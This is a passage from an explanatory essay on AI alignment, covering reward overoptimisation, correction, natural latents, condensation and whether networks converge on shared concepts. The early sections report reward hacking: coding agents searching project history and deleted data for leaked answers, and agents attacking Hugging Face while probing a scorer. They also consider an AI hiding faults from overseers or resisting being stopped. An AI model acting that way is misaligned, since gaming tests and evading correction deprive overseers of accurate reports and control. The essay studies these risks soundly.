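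Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable model didn't over-optimise sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that train directly on comparisons, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

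These results favour repeated correction. If developers divide the same distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final score will rise by βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test, and the formula must fail if the stages are too short.

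Scores fell in this experiment even though open reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because value and error are linked, so that the features that most mislead a reward model also make answers worse. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers tend to be better and keep rewarding length after answers become tedious.

The experiment also left out two important sources of error. It used a large reward model in place of people, so the results don't cover the gap between what people rate highly and what they want. The language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

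Newer systems show many examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that could use tools and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models succeeded at 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, so a model could do well without cheating, at least on this test.

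Models behaved worse on tasks chosen for their difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard problems from three large software projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times per problem. Models are normally rewarded on such problems for passing hidden tests. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model looked for one. They usually made an honest attempt first, then searched the project's history for a later fix when they got stuck. Some also examined deleted data or searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code.

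Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke cheating and found few attempts on easy ones, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary use. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The models kept searching even when there was nothing to find, so the habit can persist after it stops being useful. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

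If Gui is right about the cause, developers can fix the problem by cleaning up the training environments, as advocates of correction would hope. But they first have to notice that answers have leaked, and a model that copies an answer passes the same tests as one that works it out.

### Errors that nobody notices in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that correction can work in their model. At regular intervals, a person gives the AI a new proxy based on the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Each step improves true utility if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and leaves the person free to change the proxy.

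Neth points out that choosing the right attributes requires measuring them, and people use proxies because they can't measure everything. He considers a less demanding strategy, in which people watch how things are going and stop the AI if they get worse, without having to know how much worse or which attribute is responsible. But harm may take years to appear, and it may be hard to tell whether the AI caused it. The strategy also works only if the AI lets people stop it.

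Defenders of exact definitions expect these conditions to fail just when they matter most. An AI that understands how its overseers will respond to a mistake has a reason to hide it if being corrected would interfere with its goals. Even without deception, correction can leave hidden faults. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous habits and its testers can detect 90 of them. After the developers remove those 90, the model passes every test but still has the other ten. If those ten matter only when the model controls something important, such as the training of its successor, people might discover them after they can no longer correct the model.

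This is a serious objection to relying on correction alone, but exact definitions are not the only possible remedy. Developers can also look for hidden faults with better tests and by examining a model's internal workings, and they can limit what it controls in the meantime. The cheating that Gui found is some evidence that people can notice faults in time to act on them, though we know only about the faults that somebody caught.

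The size of each step in capability therefore matters. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, overseers have a good chance of noticing an error while it is still easy to fix. With a large jump, developers could go from a system too weak to hide its faults to one they can't stop, without any intermediate systems to learn from.

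## When two minds must share a concept

Overseers who correct an AI a little at a time still have to convey what it got wrong, and researchers who search a network for a target have to recognise it. Both groups rely on the AI having concepts close to human ones. Researchers can test existing networks for such concepts, but a theorem about when an AI must have them would also cover systems that nobody has built yet.

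### What survives over long distances

Collisions in a box of gas soon erase everything an observer knows about the molecules except a few totals, such as their energy. Each air molecule collides several billion times a second. If each collision multiplied the observer's uncertainty about a molecule's velocity by only ten, an error of one part in 10³⁰ would grow as large as the velocity itself after 30 collisions, or a few billionths of a second. After that, the observer can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how likely each molecular speed is at a given temperature. The observer still knows the total energy because collisions only move it from one molecule to another.

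The Telephone Theorem extends this idea to any chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. It is named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. According to *The Plan*, the result is that information that travels a long way through time or space must be approximately conserved.

For example, suppose a line of people passes on the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Everyone repeats the first answer correctly, but each person has a 1% chance of reversing the second. After ten people, the second answer is still right 91% of the time. After 100 people, that falls to 57%, and after 500 it is no better than a guess, so only the first answer is still reliable.

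The proof uses the fact that each person in the line can have no more information about the original message than the person before them. This information can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From then on, each person has almost exactly the same information about the original as the next, so whatever still gets through passes along the line almost unchanged.

Critics who formalised Wentworth's early results in 2023 pointed out that this doesn't limit how much gets through. If everyone in the line had a perfect memory, a message of any length would survive intact. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries, and he admitted that he had been overexcited and claimed too much. The critics also objected that the theorem describes the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts matter only at moderate distances. The speed of a rotating gear,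 for example, matters across the room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite cases, and said this had proved harder than he expected.

Another critic shared the hope behind the research but thought Wentworth had oversold his results. One early theorem about information with many copies applied only to infinitely many variables, and the critic asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many. A second theorem assumed that a small summary of the observations existed, which was what the critic wanted explained. Wentworth accepted that this was a big gap. He also withdrew a proof that high-level summaries would lead to a convenient family of probability distributions, and said there was an 80% chance that the claim was false.

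### Mediators and redundant variables

The main results in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) apply to as few as two observations, without infinite limits, and allow for small errors.

They use two ideas. The first is mediation. Suppose someone keeps rolling a die that may be loaded. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence that the die favours six. But someone who already knew exactly how the die was loaded would learn nothing more about the next roll from the earlier ones. The die's bias is therefore a mediator between the rolls. In general, a latent variable Λ mediates between two observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

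P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This is the same as requiring I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, where I is the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once Λ is known.

The second idea is redundancy. In a photograph of a bicycle, you can tell the bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame. A variable Λ′ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if you can work it out from either one alone, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In terms of entropy, H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂) are both zero, where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, after learning B. In the approximate version, both entropies only have to be small.

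A variable can have one property without the other. The die's bias mediates between single rolls, but you can't determine it from a single roll. The bicycle's colour is visible in every patch, but the patches may also share the same lighting, which the colour doesn't explain. A natural latent has both properties. In a gas that has reached equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

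### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between two patches of the photograph, and someone who knows Λ thinks the bicycle is red with probability p. They could work out the colour from either patch alone. The patches are independent given Λ, so the two answers are independent too, and the chance that exactly one of them is red is 2p(1 − p). But the answers can never differ, because both are the bicycle's actual colour. So p must be 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines whether the bicycle is red. The same argument works for every other colour.

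The proof is even shorter in terms of entropy:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

The first step holds because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both Λ′, and a variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy. The second holds because calculations on X₁ cannot create information about X₂, or vice versa.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion. Let ε₁ be the mutual information between the observations that remains once Λ is known, and let ε₂ be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either observation alone. Then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

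Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. She thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε₁ is zero. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, because Carol can get it by counting the first batch and nearly always infer it from the second.

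She is likely to get it wrong only if the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, and the true bias has a 6% chance of being that close to one half. In those cases, she has roughly one bit of uncertainty about the majority, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

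This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only the second batch's error has to be counted, which halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.04 bits.

### Translating between Alice and Bob

The theorem gives a condition under which one mind's concept must be present in another mind. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between them. Alice doesn't know which variable Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

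The "if" part follows from the previous theorem. Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well. That makes it redundant, and since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent. If Bob's variable is a natural latent too, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

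The weather is an example of how this can fail. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day's weather matches the previous day's 90% of the time. Alice could explain the connection between Monday and Tuesday using Monday's weather, while Bob could use Tuesday's. Both are mediators and lead to the same predictions, but the two days' weather differs one time in ten, so neither mediator can replace the other. All four combinations of wet and dry days can occur, so no informative fact about the weather can be worked out with certainty both from Monday alone and from Tuesday alone. Therefore, no exact natural latent exists here.

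Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observations and explains everything else they have in common. Few real things meet this standard, so the interesting cases are approximate.

When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Wentworth and Lorell think these properties explain why many different minds would come to use it. A mind with limited capacity benefits from predicting one thing from another using as little information as possible, and a mind with unreliable inputs benefits from tracking information it can get from several places. These are plausible reasons to expect convergence, but they are not part of the theorems, which don't describe how minds learn.

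The result could also help with changes of ontology. Newton's concepts still work in Einstein's theory when speeds are low and gravity is weak. If scientists build a theory out of natural latents, those concepts will carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and fully explains the connection between them. If designers defined an AI's goal in terms of a natural latent, the goal might likewise survive a change in the AI's model of the world.

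### What the theorems leave out

Alice and Bob have to agree about how likely each combination of X₁ and X₂ is, but they can disagree about everything else. This requirement is reasonable for a gas, whose molecules neither can track, but less so for human behaviour, which a very capable AI might predict much better than people can.

They also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. The critics of 2023 showed that a latent can be natural under one division and not under another. Suppose two particles on a line are either both at −1 or both at +1. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, you can tell from either one which side the pair is on, so the side is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, the side is no longer redundant, because the distance is always zero and you can't learn the side from it. Wentworth replied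 that things mostly affect their neighbours, which makes it natural to divide the world into patches of space. One of the critics wasn't convinced, because physicists often find it reasonable to use a centre of mass. Wentworth's answer works well for gases and trees, but it's less clear what the natural divisions are in a conversation or a friendship.

Bob's latent variable must also explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If his model is cruder and leaves two bits unexplained, the theorem allows at least two bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable once his is known. A yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit, so the theorem would allow Bob's variable to reveal nothing about Alice's.

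Even if Bob's variable determines Alice's, she may not be able to find her concept in it. For example, he could store the temperature of a gas in encrypted form. His variable would still contain the temperature, but nobody could read it without breaking the encryption. Wentworth agreed with critics that his earlier results had ignored this problem, and the newer theorems don't solve it either. This limits their use for finding a concept inside a network, which retargeting the search requires.

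The theorems aren't specific to human values, and some concepts fit the definition awkwardly. One reader asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor make three objects, but you can't tell that from the rug alone. Similarly, if two people divide some money, you can't tell whether the division was fair from one person's share alone. Fairness might be redundant over a different pair of observations, such as two decisions by the same judge, but someone would have to choose those observations first.

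The 2025 paper is nevertheless an advance. It resolves the complaint about infinite limits, and its proofs are short enough for anyone who knows some probability theory to check. Within its assumptions, two minds can have very different internal models and still be guaranteed to share a concept. The objections about encoding and how to divide up the world remain.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is the main rival. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using an imaginary information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is for them to carry as little text as possible.

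If all the information were in one big notebook, the clerks would have to carry everything to answer a single question, but if every answer had its own notebook, they would often carry the same material twice. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations, so it is better to put those in a third notebook with both tags. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), contrasts this with ordinary compression, which saves space by mixing all the information together.

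In the mathematical version, the answers are variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebooks are latent variables. Let Y(S) be the latent variable whose tags are the set S. Anyone who has all the latent variables tagged with a given answer must be able to reconstruct that answer. The cost of a group of questions A is

cost(A) = the sum of H(Y(S) | all latent variables with every tag in S and at least one more), over every S that overlaps A.

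The formula uses conditional entropy because the clerks always fetch the more widely tagged notebooks along with Y(S) and can use them to interpret it. The formula's value can never be less than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that minimum for every group of questions, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. Then three words are each picked at random from that topic: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic carries one bit of information and each word choice adds another, for four bits in total. The table shows how many bits are needed for each of three ways of storing this information.

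| Question about | Each word stored separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the second method is always the most efficient, because it stores the topic once and tags it with every word that depends on it. The topic is also a natural latent, because you can infer it from any one word, and once you know it, the words are independent.

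Eisenstat's main result is that two people who condense the same variables well must end up with similar concepts. If both condensations are perfect, then for any set of tags S, the latent variables whose tags include S in one condensation together determine those in the other, and vice versa. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which some information may have leaked into neighbouring concepts.

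Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, prove that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this. Anyone with a natural latent can build a condensation by tagging the latent with every observation and also storing each observation separately. Conversely, for any set of observations, a good condensation contains a weak kind of natural latent that you can recover from all but one of them. The advantage of condensation is that it can separate concepts at several levels, which a single natural latent would not do. In Gillen and Chiang's example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate variables for the position of each cluster, the position of each group and the shape that all the clusters share.

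Condensation has its own problems. Demski notes that a perfect condensation may not exist, even approximately. One example is the leaking device described earlier, with its secret key, electricity reading and radio signal. Any two of these are independent but together determine the third, so all three contain only two bits of information between them. No two have anything in common to put in a shared notebook, and if each is stored separately, answering a question about all three means reading three bits. Putting everything in a single notebook avoids this, but then a question about just one of them requires reading two bits instead of one. Demski also points out that the theory counts only the effort of fetching information, not of thinking about it, and that the rule about tags seems artificial.

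In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for less demanding conditions that still lead to agreement. In one of his examples, each observation is the sum of two dice rolls, and each die contributes to many observations. Under suitable conditions, two people who each find a good enough condensation should arrive at matching concepts, in this case the biases of the individual dice. He calls the example somewhat artificial and would like more realistic ones. Pictures are harder because the shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are different concepts that depend on many of the same points.

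Sometimes he hopes only for a looser match. Suppose two observers summarise a random walk, in which someone steps forwards or backwards at random, by recording the walker's position at different moments. Their records don't match one-to-one, but each observer could estimate any of the other's entries from a few of their own. Two minds could then translate between their concepts even if they had no concept in common.

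Kirchner has begun trying the theory on small language models. When he planted shared concepts in artificial data, the method that recovered them best also had the best condensation score. But he has not tested Eisenstat's main claim, which would mean checking whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

### What Wentworth and Lorell still need

In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell list several things that natural latents don't yet provide, including an account of how to represent the information. They note that technical diagrams, such as circuit diagrams and dependency charts, nearly always consist of boxes joined by lines, and they ask whether every high-level description can take this form. A reader suggested that people draw the diagrams they can follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If the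 reader is right, the popularity of these diagrams may be due more to human minds than to the world, and an AI that could follow more arrows might not share our preference for such diagrams.

As mentioned earlier, we lack a general way to find high-level laws, so sharing concepts also doesn't guarantee knowing the laws that relate them. An AI and a person could both have the concepts of pressure, volume and temperature and still have to work out separately how a change in one affects the others.

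The third gap is in going from a summary back to the details. Knowing the temperature of a gas should make it possible to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules for a small region. But those molecules also depend on the ones just outside the region, so someone would first have to generate a realistic boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to do that either. A solution could help researchers check an AI's concepts. If they found what looked like the concept of a tree inside a network, they could use it to generate detailed examples and see whether people would call them trees.

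## Whether trained networks converge on the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two minds must share a concept, but they don't establish whether real networks meet those conditions. Other researchers compare trained networks that differ in design or training data, or that learned from pictures instead of text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either might recover the underlying reality.

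### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. They can't compare the numbers directly, because each network has its own map.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, then the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. If three items appear on both lists, the score for that picture is 0.3. The average over all the pictures measures how well the two models agree.

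Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the scores only reached about 0.16. At that level, the two lists of ten share 1.6 items on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. This is clearly above chance but far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on the most tasks were the most alike.

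They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove that some networks would converge in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell things that occurred close together from things paired at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity of two things a and b equal, up to a constant, to

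log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If clouds and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the network should place them close together. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1% of scenes. The ratio would then be 1, and its logarithm 0.

Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Pictures of clouds and umbrellas then occur together as often as sentences about them, so a network trained on pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on sentences. The one-to-one match is the argument's weak point, because a real picture has many possible captions and many captions fit more than one picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. Their examples are the experience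 of watching a total eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph.

### What the re-tests changed

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike regardless of what they learned. First, with about a thousand pictures and thousands of dimensions, some popular measures show similarity even between unrelated sets of numbers. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so the best score could be high by chance alone.

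To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, many times on data shuffled so that captions no longer matched pictures. They then counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If that threshold is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, for example, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models about which inputs were neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

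*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that, after correction, the models agreed about relationships across the whole dataset as well as local ones, but the agreement weakened as the researchers required distances to match more strictly. This weakening matters less for alignment than it might seem, because two people can share the concept of a dog without agreeing on exactly how much a fox resembles one.

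The size of the picture collection is a more serious problem. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few vehicles besides a given car, so any model that distinguishes vehicles from animals will find the same neighbours for that car. In a set of millions, a vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be captions that mention the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures, when the search covered 15 million items instead of 1,024. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

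The agreement between vision and language models returned when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, or 150,000 of 15 million items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

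One of their measurements fits this conclusion less well. They ranked pictures by similarity within single categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models. For rankings across all the pictures, the figure was only 51–58%. If the models shared nothing finer than categories, we would expect much lower agreement within a category.

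Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to the use of Wikipedia captions, which are often short and noisy. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement didn't correlate significantly with scores on a maths test, which has much less to do with what things look like.

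With better captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their results restore the trend for broad categories but don't resolve the disagreement over details.

How much the details of a concept matter depends on what an AI does with it. Broad agreement on what counts as a tree is probably enough for an AI asked to water the trees. An AI that tried to maximise the number of trees in the world would be more likely to produce borderline cases that are easy to make and count as trees only by its own standard.

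### Translating without a dictionary

Shared neighbours are one sign that two models arrange concepts in the same way. A harder test is to align the two arrangements without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent passages. Earlier methods usually needed some passages that both models had embedded. Jha and colleagues instead used a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

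They trained a translator to meet several demands. A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original embedding. Translation should also preserve the distances between passages. Similarly, someone could match two unlabeled maps of the same city by aligning their road layouts.

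When the two models were built on different underlying networks, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one between 82% and 100% of the time. Without translation, the correct embedding was almost never the closest. The translator was given no information about which passages matched, so it could succeed only because the two models arranged text in similar ways.

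The results were much weaker on text less like the training data, which consisted of questions and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy for models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. It ranged from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which had trained on pictures as well as text. The training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Overall, the results are strong evidence that text models organise familiar material alike, but a system that has to find a concept in unfamiliar material may not succeed as well.

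### Using one network's concepts to steer another

Networks that represent their inputs similarly may still process them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found this in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also found that untrained networks were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' representations are. Network size can inflate CKA, but the comparison still suggests that a high score may come from a shared architecture rather than from anything the networks learned.

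In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how networks use their representations. For each word, they calculated which direction of change in a network's internal activity would most increase its tendency to produce that word. Language models from different families arranged these directions similarly, scoring 0.78 on a version of CKA corrected for chance. The score dropped to 0.57 when the researchers randomised the networks' internal layers but kept their trained output weights, so training those layers increased the similarity. A single rotation fitted on some of the words also approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's for held-out words.

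They then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated it to fit a model that answers questions about pictures and added it while that model processed a photograph of a dog. The model's answer changed to "elephant". In a picture made of two dog photographs side by side, they could alter one half and leave the other alone. Across many pairs of objects, and with directions from four language models, the answer for the altered half changed to the new object 92% of the time.

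The picture model had trained on images paired with text, so it could have learned the connection from those pairs. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions from language models raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold, and directions from the classifiers could also steer the language models. But the effect was only 20–23% of that from the receiving network's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related categories. This fits the finding that vision and language share broad categories more than details.

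The classifiers hadn't trained on text, but people had sorted their training photographs into 1,000 categories. Murphy and Brostow found a worse match for vision networks trained without such labels than for networks with random layers. They think their method works only on networks trained end to end to produce meaningful outputs. It is also possible that much of the classifiers' match came from the labels, which gave them the same categories that people use when they write.

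### Brains and colours

If networks and people converge because they face the same world, networks should also come to resemble brains. Huh and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks represented images in ways that resembled brain activity. Networks also judged the similarity of pictures much as people do, even when their training didn't involve imitating people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from the hypothesis that models should match brain activity better if they are larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on several kinds of data rather than just one. These predictions are useful because they could turn out to be false. But even if all three hold, a general resemblance to brain activity wouldn't show whether a network has any particular human concept.

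Huh and colleagues made a more specific comparison using colour. They predicted how similar colours are from how often they appear near one another in photographs. They also examined how language models trained only on text represent the names of colours. Both methods roughly matched the similarities that people perceive between colours.

But colour also shows how hard it is to separate the world from the observer. People perceive colours as they do partly because their eyes have three types of cone cell, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit those eyes. An animal with different receptors would group the same wavelengths differently. The photographs and the text may therefore agree because both reflect human colour vision.

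### Shared data or a shared world

The networks in every result so far learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, and many have similar architectures, which could explain why they converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

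Researchers may also notice some matches between networks more readily than others. They have found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in different vision models. But networks also contain neurons that respond to odd mixtures, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a match between two of these is harder to recognise than a match between two neurons that each respond to a single concept.

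A defender can reply that the cause of convergence doesn't matter much, because if training on human data gives an AI human concepts, developers can use them whether or not aliens would share them. This is a good reply for systems that learn mostly from people, but it is less reassuring for a system that learns mainly from its own experiments or from instruments that detect things people can't. Researchers would have to compare networks trained on data that people hadn't described, labelled or selected to find out whether the world alone is enough to produce the same concepts.

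### Observers with different senses and aims

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that two systems in the same environment can need different concepts. A robot with a black-and-white camera has no use for "blue", although a robot with a color camera in the same room might. Different aims can also call for different concepts. If one program earns points for lighting up the top half of a screen and another for lighting up its outer rim, "top half" is a useful concept for the first and "rim" for the second. Nothing about the screen makes either concept more natural.

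Defenders answer that both programs would need both concepts if they shared a screen and had to predict each other's moves. Missing senses needn't prevent understanding either, since some deafblind people have learned to follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. On this view, a very capable system needs nearly all the natural concepts, while a limited one can manage with a few.

This reply is strong for very capable AI, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because whenever two systems fail to converge, a defender can say that at least one of them wasn't capable enough. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete could turn out to be false even for weak systems, but the similarity scores in these experiments don't test that claim.

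A second objection concerns the best example of a natural abstraction, the energy and temperature of a gas. Critics point out that even thermodynamics requires someone to choose which details to average over. Suppose a box has N atoms of one isotope of neon on the left of a partition and N atoms of another isotope on the right, at the same pressure and temperature, and someone removes the partition. A physicist who can distinguish the isotopes calculates that the entropy, a measure of disorder, has risen by 2N ln 2 in units of Boltzmann's constant. A physicist who can't distinguish them calculates that it hasn't changed. Both make correct predictions about the experiments they can do, but only someone who can separate the isotopes could have used the mixing to do work.

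The critics add that physicists use different theories at different scales, and that the transition between theories isn't always smooth. There may therefore be no single description of the world that every mind would converge on.

The objection shows that concepts aren't entirely independent of observers. But given what observers can measure and control, they can't choose which summaries work. For example, both physicists need the temperature of the neon. An AI could have concepts for scales we can't measure and still share our concepts for things of our own size. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one and closer to what alignment requires.

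More capable models might still move past human concepts, though there is little sign of this yet. In Murphy and Brostow's experiments, agreement between language models rose with size up to about a billion parameters, then stayed level in larger models. But their largest language model had 32 billion parameters, and none of these experiments involved a system far beyond human ability. Such a system would probably still use our concepts to predict us, much as engineers still use Newton's laws, but it might use better ones for its own plans. A researcher who found the concept "tree" inside it could then be looking at one that no longer guided its decisions.

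### What similar geometry leaves open

Two networks could get a perfect similarity score and still use a concept in opposite ways. Suppose one network represents each statement by a number from −1 for a lie to 1 for an honest answer, and another uses the same numbers with the signs reversed. The distances between statements are identical, so comparing distances or neighbours would show perfect agreement. But if both networks favour statements with high numbers, one will be honest and the other will lie. Steering experiments could detect the difference because they measure what a network does. However, Murphy and Brostow's main tests used single words, and those with pictures used the names of objects.

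Convergence is even harder to assess for contested concepts such as fairness. When a vision model and a language model agree about dogs, the photographs provide some check on the text, even though people took them. There is no comparable collection of photographs of fairness. Researchers can compare two language models, but both will have learned from much the same human arguments, so their agreement may reflect only what they read. The people who wrote those arguments also disagreed about whether a fair division gives everyone an equal share, rewards work or meets the greatest need. Even if two models represented all of these ideas identically, that would not settle which idea an AI should act on when asked to be fair.

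## What language models show about concepts of human values

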